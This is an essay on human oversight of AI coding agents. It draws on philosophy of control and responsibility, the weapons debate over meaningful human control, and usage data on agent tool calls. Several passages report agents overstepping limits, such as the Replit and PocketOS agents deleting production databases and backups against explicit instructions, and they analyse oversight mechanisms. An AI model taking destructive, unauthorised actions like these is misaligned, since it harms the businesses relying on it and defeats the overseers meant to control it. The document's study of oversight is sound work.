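# When a human overseer is in control of what an AI agent does

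## AI agents, overseers and kinds of control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions, such as running commands or sending email, with limited human input. Definitions vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, while *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) emphasizes long sequences of actions and limited human oversight. The overseer is the person who supervises an agent and answers for its use. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), this person typically has the authority to influence what the system does. An overseer can have this authority without being in control. Whether they control the agent depends on what they can foresee, understand and stop, and on which of several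 meanings of "control" is intended.

### From instruction to result

Suppose a developer at a small company works with a coding agent. The agent can edit the company's software, run shell commands (typed instructions that can make a computer do nearly anything its user could do) and access the production database, which holds live customer records. The developer types one sentence telling the agent that customers say their invoice totals are wrong and asking it to find out why and fix the problem.

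The agent searches the code for "invoice", opens the matching files and pulls a few of the wrong invoices from the database. The totals are off by a cent, which suggests a rounding error. It edits a file, runs the tests, sees two of them fail, reads the error messages, edits again and reruns the tests. The code is now right, but the invoices already in the database are still wrong, so the agent writes a command that recalculates and overwrites them. The developer had not mentioned that step or ruled it out.

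Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for its coding agent, describes this cycle as gathering context, acting, checking the result and repeating until the task is done. What the agent learns from one step determines the next, so no full list of its actions exists when the developer presses Enter. Claude Code has a mode that lets the developer ask for a plan first, but a plan written before the tests have failed cannot include the repairs.

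The number of actions an agent takes varies widely. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's counterpart, and counted the tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. A session is a whole conversation, and a request is one instruction from the user within it.

| Tool calls | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
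|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
| Per session | 25 | 101.4 | 176 | 1,438 |

A typical request takes so few actions that a developer could easily read them all. A small share of requests take hundreds, and people's ambitious jobs are among them. On *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test of long software upgrades, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 101 tool calls per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 163. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user gives feedback as the agent works, one of the longest runs took the agent more than 1,000 steps, and the user made 332 tool calls just to inspect the work.

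Such counts arise partly because each action is small. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 18,000 real sessions and found that shell commands, mostly for routine handling of files and version history, made up more than 45% of tool calls. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also delegated at least one task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and sends back a summary.

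The consequences of a mistake vary greatly from one action to another. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot do this for actions on databases and other remote systems. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online data-science community, lost 2.5 years of data when Claude Code ran destructive commands during a server migration, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). In the invoice job, perhaps sixty actions are harmless and one is not, and that one looks much like the others as it scrolls past.

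### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms place a person such as the developer "in" or "on" a loop, but Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that people use these terms inconsistently. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the person's role in causal rather than spatial terms. Put simply, they ask what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is in the loop if the process stops until they act. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent asks before each file edit or shell command and waits for an answer. Baum and Laux call such a person a gate. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even if it has become routine, because the action does not take effect without it.

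A person is on the loop when the process carries on without their action, but they could have prevented or changed the result. The developer lets the agent run, watches the terminal, and can press Escape to cancel the current action. Baum and Laux call this a switch. An older scale of automation levels puts the two arrangements one step apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role changes in kind at that step. They seem right, because a developer who goes to make tea halts the agent at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6.

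A person over the loop works before and after the run. The developer gives the agent a database account that can read records but not change them, lists the commands it may use freely, writes down when it must come back and ask, and reads the log at the end. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, who take the phrase "over the loop" from Singh and Szajnfarber's taxonomy, describe a cycle of specification, action and inspection in which each inspection feeds the next specification. (Baum and Laux file the setting of limits under "on the loop", as an anticipatory form of it. The label matters less than the timing.)

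One developer can hold all three positions in an afternoon, by approving shell commands one at a time, watching file edits as they happen, and having restricted the database account that morning. People also move between positions. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40% and also interrupted it more often. Claude Code's default has also changed. In February 2026 it required a person to approve each action; newer versions start in a mode where an automatic classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

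A person can wrongly believe that an AI agent needs their approval to act. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Because the agent could disregard those instructions, Lemkin's approval was not necessary for the deletion, so he was not in the loop on Baum and Laux's definition. For approval to be necessary, the software around the model has to enforce it. Even then, Baum and Laux add, oversight is effective only if the person also has the information, capacity and authority to use their causal position.

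### Four things "in control" can mean

When someone says that the developer was in control of the agent, they may mean that the developer was causally involved in what happened, that the developer could have changed it, that it reflected the developer's reasons, or that the developer has to answer for it. One phrase covers all four because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) distinguish several of them in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A person in the loop may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. A person can also contribute causally to an outcome without understanding what the system can do, and a court can hold someone liable who had very little control.

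Causal involvement requires the least of a person. Last spring the developer saved a database password in a shared settings file, as company rules required. Tonight a colleague's agent finds the password and uses it to wipe a table. The deletion would not have happened without that file. But the developer was asleep, didn't want the table wiped and broke no rule, and nobody would hold them to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes this difference as one between causal and moral responsibility.

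A person can have the ability to change an outcome, which philosophers call regulative control, without ever using it. Suppose the developer has administrator rights on the machine where the colleague's agent is running and could stop the agent with one command. The developer has no part in the job, no view on how it should turn out and no duty to watch it. They may not even know that the agent is running, in which case their ability to stop it is useless.

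An outcome can reflect the developer's reasons without the developer's help. Suppose the developer has wanted an old export script gone for months because it leaks customers' email addresses. The colleague's agent finds the leak and removes the script for that reason; it would have left the script alone if there had been no leak. The developer hears about it on Monday and is pleased. This case separates the developer's reasons from the developer's involvement less cleanly than the other cases do. If an agent follows the developer's own priorities, and would change course if they changed, it must have got them from the developer somehow, even if only through a settings file.

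A rota can make a person answerable for an AI agent they do not control. Suppose a company names a developer as this week's overseer of an agent that the developer did not configure, did not start and cannot stop. If the agent overwrites invoices in a way nobody wanted, the customers' complaints go to the developer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that when the law assigns responsibility without the matching control, the result may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Baum and colleagues defend a form of answerability that holds regardless of fault, but they base it on the person's earlier opportunity to take precautions, which this developer did not have.

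A real incident can involve some of the four kinds of control and lack others. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single call to the cloud provider destroyed both the data and the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Somebody had set the agent to work, so a human was causally involved, and the company was answerable to its customers. But the outcome went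 against the stated reasons, and nine seconds left hardly any time to change it. Whether a human was in control of the agent therefore depends on which kind of control is meant.

### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility, in the sense that makes it appropriate to praise or blame a person, usually has two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists a control condition (did the person act freely?) and an epistemic, or knowledge, condition (was the person aware of what they were doing?). Most philosophers hold that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

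In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him, even though he had full control over his finger. Four things seem relevant to blame: that he knew what he was doing, knew what made it wrong, knew what might follow, and believed he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute each of these, and many require only that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable, not that the person foresaw them.

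The developer can easily end up in John's position. Suppose the agent asks to run a script named "cleanup". The developer assumes it clears temporary files and approves it, and the script deletes last year's invoices. The developer approved it freely, and the agent would have stopped without the approval, but the developer didn't know what the script would do. Ignorance does not always excuse, though. John might have walked past a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill, and the developer might have approved the script without opening it. In such cases, most philosophers trace the blame to the earlier failure to find out.

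Philosophers also disagree about what the control condition requires. One standard answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the person could have done otherwise, which matches the second of the four senses. The main rival, guidance control, requires that the action came from the person's own reasons-responsive way of deciding. The orthodox view treats control and knowledge as separate conditions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* names philosophers who treat knowledge as a component of control, and a more radical group who deny that responsibility has a distinct knowledge condition. The orthodox view and the first alternative differ little in practice for an overseer, because on both views a developer who cannot tell what a command will do lacks something that responsibility requires.

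### Meaningful human control

The same difficulty arose in the weapons debate of the 2010s, where the stakes were much higher. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" for what autonomous weapons threatened to remove, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits it with the term. The group began circulating briefing papers to diplomats in Geneva in 2013. It argued from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" marked the threshold between pressing that button and having substantive control, and Article 36 deliberately left open where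 the threshold lies.

It did list factors that would bear on the answer: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and a framework of accountability. It also inferred that, in settings of equal complexity, the longer a system operates by itself and the wider the area it covers, the less predictable it becomes and the less control its user has. This inference applies almost unchanged to coding agents.

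States took up the phrase without agreeing on rules. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that a review conference in Geneva had produced no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express reported that the countries there did agree to open a path towards some agreement (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

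The idea spread faster outside the weapons talks. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven objected that policymakers and designers had a principle but no detailed theory of what it meant. They offered a theory based on the philosophy of moral responsibility and began to extend it to self-driving cars. By 2026, Baum and colleagues were applying the same framework to AI agents, using the example of one that answers a researcher's email. Article 36 could at least tie its demand to the individual attack, a unit already present in the law of war. The developer with the invoice problem has no such unit, only a one-sentence instruction and some sixty actions that vary widely in importance. What must the developer foresee and be able to do for those actions to be under their control?

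## Guidance control and what it says about an overseer

The simplest answer is that the developer controls the invoice job as long as they could have stopped it. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt cast doubt on answers of this kind with a thought experiment in which a person seems responsible for an act they could not have avoided. Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which includes the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, presents an influential theory of control that grew out of this thought experiment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later based their account of control over machines on the theory. It was developed for ordinary human actions, and whether it also works for machines depends on its details.

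### Responsible without an alternative

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, tells a version of Frankfurt's story. Jones is in a voting booth choosing between Gore and Bush. Black, a neurosurgeon who works with the Democrats, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. The device does nothing if Jones is about to choose Gore, but if his brain shows the pattern that precedes a choice of Bush, it will stimulate his brain so that he chooses Gore and votes for him. Jones thinks it over and votes for Gore on his own. He could not have voted for Bush, yet he seems responsible for voting for Gore, because the device that took away his alternative played no part in producing his vote.

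Critics argue that Jones still had an alternative, since he could at least have shown the other brain pattern. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to matter, because showing a pattern is involuntary and the vote that followed would not have been free. Keith Wyma points to a larger alternative. He remembers learning to ride a bicycle at four, with his father running beside him, holding him lightly and ready to tighten his grip. Wyma could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough to need steadying, and because he didn't, he thinks the ride was his own achievement. In the same way, he argues, Jones could have faltered and so escaped responsibility for the vote. Fischer replies that Jones would have escaped it only by accident.

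The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of philosophers who disagree. They argue that Jones could have voted for Bush after all, because he still had the ability to do so and Black's device would only have kept him from using it. Susan Wolf accepts Frankfurt's conclusion for praise but holds that blame requires an alternative. If she is right, an overseer's power to stop an AI agent matters a great deal, because people usually start asking about the overseer when something has gone wrong.

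Fischer uses the case to separate guidance control from regulative control. In Fischer (1997), *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, a driver turns right in a car that works normally. The driver guides the car to the right and could have guided it to the left. Suppose instead that the steering has a hidden fault that would send the car to the right in just the same way if the driver tried to go anywhere else. The driver, unaware of the fault, turns right, and the steering works as it should. The driver has guidance control in both cases, because the driver guides the car in the same way, but has regulative control only in the first, where the car could have gone elsewhere. Guidance requires more than causing the turn, since a driver whose sneeze jerks the wheel to the right causes the turn without guiding it.

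### Responding to reasons

The careful driver exercises guidance control, which the sneezing driver lacks. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, as Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state it in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, a person exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way* that he uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the action comes about.

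Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism instead of the person because of cases like Jones's. No reason could have led Jones to vote for Bush, since Black's device would have intervened. But he actually decided by ordinary deliberation, which would have led him to vote differently if he had learned something damning about Gore. Fischer and Ravizza therefore keep the way of deciding fixed, leave out the device because it never intervened, and change the reasons.

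Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism to a stricter standard for recognizing reasons (receptivity) than for acting on them (reactivity). This is a middle position between two extremes. If the mechanism had to act on every sufficient reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, because such people ignore a sufficient reason not to. If one response in one imaginable situation were enough, someone with an insane pattern of responses would qualify.

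Receptivity has to be regular, meaning that the reasons a person would recognise form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones. Todd and Tognazzini give the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 but would recognise a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy. If they would not also recognise $6 million as a reason, and had no explanation for the difference, something would be wrong with how they decide. Receptivity does not have to be perfect, since everyone misses some reasons.

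Reactivity can be much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She would stop for $1,000 or more. If she heard that her mother was badly hurt, she would admit that she ought to go but keep dancing. She can still be responsible for staying. Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible situation in which she would stop for a sufficient reason, because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

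A person with a phobia can fail to meet this condition of the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help and that helping would carry no serious risk. He recognises the reason to go out, but his fear keeps him from acting on it.

The "all of a piece" claim is the weakest part of the account. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Brown, a drug addict who would refuse the drug only if he had a very strong reason. They argue that such a reason would give him extra energy or focus, and so engage a different mechanism. Michael McKenna objects that one could just as well describe a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons, and that the theory gives no reason to prefer either description. Fischer has since written that he could give up the claim if he had to.

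### Making the mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond well to reasons even when someone else created it. In a case from Alfred Mele, brainwashers turn Beth into a near psychological duplicate of another woman, Ann, overnight and without Beth's knowledge. The next day Beth responds to reasons as well as Ann does, but she does not seem free in the way Ann is.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore add ownership. A person owns a mechanism by taking responsibility for it, which has three conditions. The person must see that their decisions have effects in the world. They must accept that others may fairly respond to them because of those effects, for example with gratitude or resentment. And they must hold both views because the evidence supports them, not because someone tricked them. Most people meet these conditions as they grow up, but Beth has not met them for the motives she woke up with.

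A person can take ownership of a mechanism without knowing what it will produce. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of someone who consciously settles an important matter by tossing a coin. They know the method is random, and they have to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result.

Two objections apply to machines as well as people. Andrew Eshleman objects that people could escape responsibility simply by failing to take it, even though others often resent exactly that refusal to see oneself as the source of a harm. The second objection is that a manipulator could implant the three required attitudes along with everything else, as in cases Derk Pereboom has constructed. Fischer grants that the manipulated people in these cases are morally responsible but denies that they are blameworthy, which seems a fairly large concession to make to keep the conditions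 unchanged.

### The instructor and the pupil

In a footnote to his car example, Fischer replaces the faulty steering with a driving instructor in a dual-control car. The pupil steers to the right. If the pupil had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have taken over and turned the car to the right anyway. Like the driver in the original example, the pupil has guidance control without regulative control.

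Fischer doesn't discuss the instructor's side of this, but most overseers of AI agents are in the instructor's position. The developer watching the agent prepare to overwrite the old invoices could press Escape, but doesn't. Like the instructor, they have some power over what happens while someone or something else steers. They have less power than the instructor, who can use a second steering wheel to send the car in a new direction, because pressing Escape only stops the agent. Black's device is better placed to intervene than either of them, since it gets its warning before Jones has made a choice.

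The agent is not quite like a pupil driver, though. It responds to reasons in some sense, since it edits the code again when a test fails. But a pupil also owns their way of driving. To meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, the agent would have to accept, on good evidence, that it is a fair target for praise and blame. If it does not, it steers without guidance control in the full sense. The developer does not have guidance control of the steering either, so possibly nobody does.

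The instructor does guide their own behaviour, including their failures to act. Fischer extends the theory to such failures with two cases. In the first, John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, a patrol of sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds that John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child. In the second case there are no sharks, but if John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped him. He never considers it. Fischer thinks that this time John is responsible for the child's not being saved, even though he again could not have saved the child.

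Control of a failure to act requires that the failure come from the person's own responsive mechanism and that a different bodily movement would have led to a different outcome. John does not meet the second condition in the sharks case, because moving differently would not have changed the outcome. He meets both in the case of the irresistible desire, because the desire played no part in how he actually decided.

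An overseer can be in a situation like the Sharks example. Suppose the developer sees the overwrite command and can't be bothered to press Escape, not knowing that the command has already reached a remote database and will finish whatever they do. They are responsible for not trying to stop it, but not for the loss. Similarly, if the developer refuses a deletion that the database account would have blocked anyway, they deserve credit for refusing but not for the survival of the records. Fischer's theory does not generally require regulative control, but someone who oversees by letting things run is responsible for the outcome only if the stop button would have worked.

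### Testing the overseer's own decision

One way to apply the theory to AI agents is to leave it unchanged and look only at what the overseer does: approving an action, refusing it, or letting the agent carry on. Suppose the agent asks to run a command on the database and the developer approves. Fischer's account of responsibility for consequences then gives the following test for whether the developer has guidance control of the resulting loss, provided that the way of deciding is the developer's own:

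1. There is some possible situation in which the developer decides in the same way, has a reason to refuse, and refuses for that reason.
2. If the developer had refused, and the request had gone through the same kind of process, the loss would not have happened.

Fischer adds that a person's reasons for refusing must form the kind of pattern that regular receptivity requires. He also excludes back-up causes that never operated from the second step. If a nightly script would have deleted the same records had the agent not done so first, the developer can still have had control of the agent's deletion.

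Applying guidance control to an overseer assumes that the overseer makes a real decision and that the software carries it out. The second assumption fails when an agent can go ahead whatever the person answers, as Jason Lemkin's did. It is harder to check whether the overseer makes a real decision. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) points out that a habit can itself respond to reasons and that a person can have taken responsibility for it, so a developer who approves without thinking may still be in control. For example, an experienced developer may approve harmless commands with barely a glance but stop at a harmful one.

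To find out whether the habit is of this kind, one would have to vary the requests. Reactivity is easy to establish, since almost any developer would refuse a command labelled "erase all customers", and on Fischer and Ravizza's view that one refusal is enough. Receptivity is harder to establish. A developer who notices "delete" but approves "truncate", a command that empties a database table just as thoroughly, looks like the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. The developer may never have learned the second word, which would make the pattern understandable, but the table would still be emptied.

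Todd and Tognazzini's main objection to the theory concerns blind spots like this. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse his friends. His mechanism responds to reasons in general, so he seems to have guidance control, but he could not recognise the reason against this slap, and it seems unfair to blame him. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that Tony's pattern is too strange to count as regular, they must also excuse him when he slaps Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Requiring that a person who sees one reason of a given type can see them all does not help either, since Tony might be blind to a whole type. Todd and Tognazzini suggest adding a condition that ties the mechanism to the reason actually present.

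Unlike Tony, who knows that the slap will hurt but does not see why that matters, the developer would care about the invoices but does not know that the command will destroy them. Fischer and Ravizza can treat the developer's ignorance as a failure to meet the separate knowledge condition for responsibility. Either way, an overseer's general good sense does not show that they controlled this action, because they also had to be able to see what was wrong with it.

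It is also hard to tell whether two decisions came from the same mechanism, meaning the same way of deciding. Suppose the developer reads each command carefully in the morning and clicks through them in the evening. If this is one mechanism, the morning's care helps to show that the evening's approvals were under control. If there are two, the evening's approvals have to be judged on their own and may well fail the test. Fischer admits that he has no explicit criterion for telling mechanisms apart. He relies on clear cases, and suggests that the vagueness does no harm if people are unsure about mechanisms only where they are also unsure about responsibility. That is a reasonable defence of a philosophical theory, but it gives little help to a company that wants to know whether its tired developer was in control.

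Even a developer who passes the test controls only the approval and what followed from it. The idea of overwriting the invoices still came from the agent. That much control may be enough for an overseer, because supervising work doesn't require doing it.

### Treating person and agent as one mechanism

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory more boldly. They concede that Fischer and Ravizza mainly had mechanisms inside one person in mind, but they draw on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 proposal that a mind can extend beyond the skull into the things a person uses. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts, and one can test the person and the machine together. For example, one can ask whether the developer and the agent, as a pair, would have left the company's old invoices alone if a court had ordered the company to preserve them.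 Responsiveness and ownership then become requirements on the whole arrangement, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call these requirements the tracking and tracing conditions.

This approach has a clear advantage for agents that take sixty actions in a row, because the developer does not need to make sixty decisions. Fischer's loose use of "mechanism" seems to allow it, as does the coin toss, in which a person takes responsibility for a method outside them. However, the approach assumes that the pair's responsiveness counts as the person's own, and that someone can take responsibility for a planning process they did not grow up with.

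Telling mechanisms apart is even harder with an AI agent. The test requires holding the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, but the company that supplies the agent may replace the underlying model overnight, and the agent may hand part of the job to a subagent. For humans, Ishtiyaque Haji identifies the mechanism by the desire behind the action and the motives and values that support that desire. It is not obvious what would play that role for a developer and a coding agent together. Carolina Sartorio does without mechanisms and looks at the actual causes of what a person does, and she counts the absence of reasons to do otherwise among them. But her proposal would not settle whether the causes inside the agent belong to the developer.

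Ownership is also harder to establish. People have a lifetime of evidence about how their own decisions turn out, but a developer in their first week with an agent has hardly any evidence about its plans. If they believe the agent will act as they would, that belief may not be based on evidence in the way the third condition requires. Eshleman's objection also applies here, since anyone who would rather not take responsibility can easily say "the AI did it".

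The most serious doubt is whether an agent that makes its own plans can be part of someone else's mechanism, since the agent does some of the weighing of reasons that Fischer and Ravizza expect to find in the person. The agent's unpredictability does not settle the matter, because people cannot foresee all their own thoughts either, and nobody concludes that those thoughts belong to someone else. A
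passenger with a train to catch tells a taxi driver to hurry. The driver considers the traffic and picks a route, and would have picked another if the passenger had said there was no rush. The route responds to the passenger's reasons, but the driver's thinking is not part of the passenger's way of deciding. Similarly, in Fischer's own example, the instructor and the pupil share a car without becoming one mechanism.

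A defender of the combined mechanism can answer that the taxi driver owns their own thinking, whereas the AI agent owns nothing, so the developer has no rival owner. That removes one obstacle, but it does not show that the planning is the developer's. Oddly, it also means that as the agent gets better at responding to reasons, the pair passes the test more easily, while the developer may contribute less to that result. If the supplier has trained the agent to protect customers' privacy, the pair will protect it even when the developer has never thought about privacy.

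Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that the reasons a system responds to may be those of its designers or of legislators rather than its operator. On their approach, a system can therefore be under human control even when the person currently overseeing it has no influence over it. Whether that person is in control depends on their own decisions, and on whether a different decision would have changed what the agent did.

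## The view that control requires predicting and being able to stop each action

A stricter answer is that the developer controls the invoice job only if they have direct control, meaning they can tell what the agent is about to do at each step and can stop it in time. This accounts well for several of the cases so far. The developer who approved the "cleanup" script lacked direct control because they did not know what the script would do, even though they could have stopped it. Jason Lemkin also lacked it, since he knew what he wanted to prevent but had no way to prevent it.

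### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that control depends on prediction comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. A machine's manual describes what it will do in normal use. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine behaves differently from what the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone burns down their house with a candle that burned normally, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

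No manual can list what a machine will do if it goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. A person has enough control only if they can predict what the machine will do and act accordingly.
3. Nobody can predict, even in principle, what a learning machine will do. This goes for its manufacturer and programmer as well as its operator.
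4. So nobody has enough control over a learning machine.
5. So it is not fair to hold anybody responsible for what it does.

When such a machine causes harm, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly answer.

Matthias spends most of the paper on step 3. In one of his cases, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she or he misses a financially costly meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it. Because it learns by trial and error, it has to make some mistakes, so a mistake does not show that anyone built it badly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it cannot predict what the lift will do at a particular time. Inspecting the software does not help much, because a neural network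 stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, examined similar limits on predicting robots that learn from experience.

A coding agent differs from the lift in that the weights of its model normally stay fixed while it works. Its actions are still hard to predict because, as Matthias also says, a programmer hands over part of their control to the environment in which the machine operates. What the agent does next depends on which files it opens and which tests fail. But "in principle" is too strong for an agent that shows each command before running it. The developer cannot predict the tenth command when they press Enter, but they can read it before it runs. Matthias considers a comparable solution for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, in which an expert would check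 every diagnosis. He rejects it because the machine is meant for places that have no expert, whereas the developer is present to check the agent's commands.

Step 2 is harder to defend. Matthias takes his idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, but he adds that a responsible person must be able to choose from a suitable set of alternatives. Their concept of guidance control was designed to avoid that requirement. Matthias's own first example also suggests that learning is not essential to the problem. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control when it falls into a hole. The technician could not see clearly because of a sandstorm, and could not react in time because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, although this vehicle has learned nothing.

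Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little to the outcome. They explain that a gap in blame would matter because people who can count on an excuse have less reason to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

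Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws to deal with the responsibility gap. Someone who favours direct control can accept his premises but conclude instead that, if responsibility requires prediction and control, people should let machines do only what a person can predict and stop.

### A human decision on each attack

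The demand for direct control is most explicit in the debate on autonomous weapons. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012) argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the attack to be morally and legally legitimate, "in each and every case". He derives this duty from the rights to life and to due process. Killing is legitimate only under narrow conditions, and he thinks only a considered and informed human decision can settle whether they hold. He does not object to automation as such. The military drones of the time could take off, land and circle by themselves, but people still made all the decisions about targeting and firing.

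Mary Ellen O'Connell (2014), in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, adds that a human must make the final decision "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Schmitt and Thurnher argue that humans always remain part of the decision because they build and program the weapon. O'Connell replies that if someone programmed a computer to kill months or years before an operation, no human is meaningfully involved in the killing. Lethal force is lawful only when it is necessary, and necessity depends on the circumstances at the time. She allows that computers may one day do what experienced battlefield lawyers do, but even a computer that replicated the human conscience would not satisfy her, because nobody could hold it accountable.

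Asaro's requirement is about how many decisions a person makes, and O'Connell's is about when they make them. A developer could meet either one without the other. If they initial each of sixty commands in a written plan in the morning, they have decided on every command, but hours before some of them run. If they approve all sixty as a batch just before the agent starts, they have decided at the right time, but not on each command.

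Neither requirement is mainly about prediction. Asaro mentions the worry that a weapon might behave so unpredictably that blaming its operator would be unfair, but a perfectly predictable weapon would still fail his test if no human had judged the attack. This makes the argument hard to extend to invoices. Asaro suggests that similar reasoning might apply to automated decisions about arrest, deportation, eviction or healthcare, all of which affect people's rights. Correcting an invoice by a cent does not obviously belong on that list. People usually want a human to check a coding agent because the agent may make mistakes, and that reason becomes weaker as agents improve.

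Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) offer a more flexible version of this view in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They want humans to act as a fail-safe, among other roles, but they reject a single level of control for all weapons. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets, selects its targets autonomously, and no international forum has challenged this. The Harpy, also Israeli, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to attack, and civilians may come into view during that time. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose strict human control over targeting by default, with exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on. A company could treat a coding agent similarly by requiring approval for every command not on an agreed list.

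In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states have endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2021 that the consensus stopped there. The Geneva review conference of November 2026 opened a path towards some agreement, but there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### What an overseer needs in order to intervene

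A person who is supposed to step in needs more than a stop button. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the fullest recent account of what else they need. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
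- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues say they use "self-control" to mean Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. However, the ability to take any available course sounds more like regulative control, which is probably what matters for an overseer whose job is to intervene.

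Sterz and colleagues require less foresight than Matthias does. An overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to do the job. How much they need to know depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this open.

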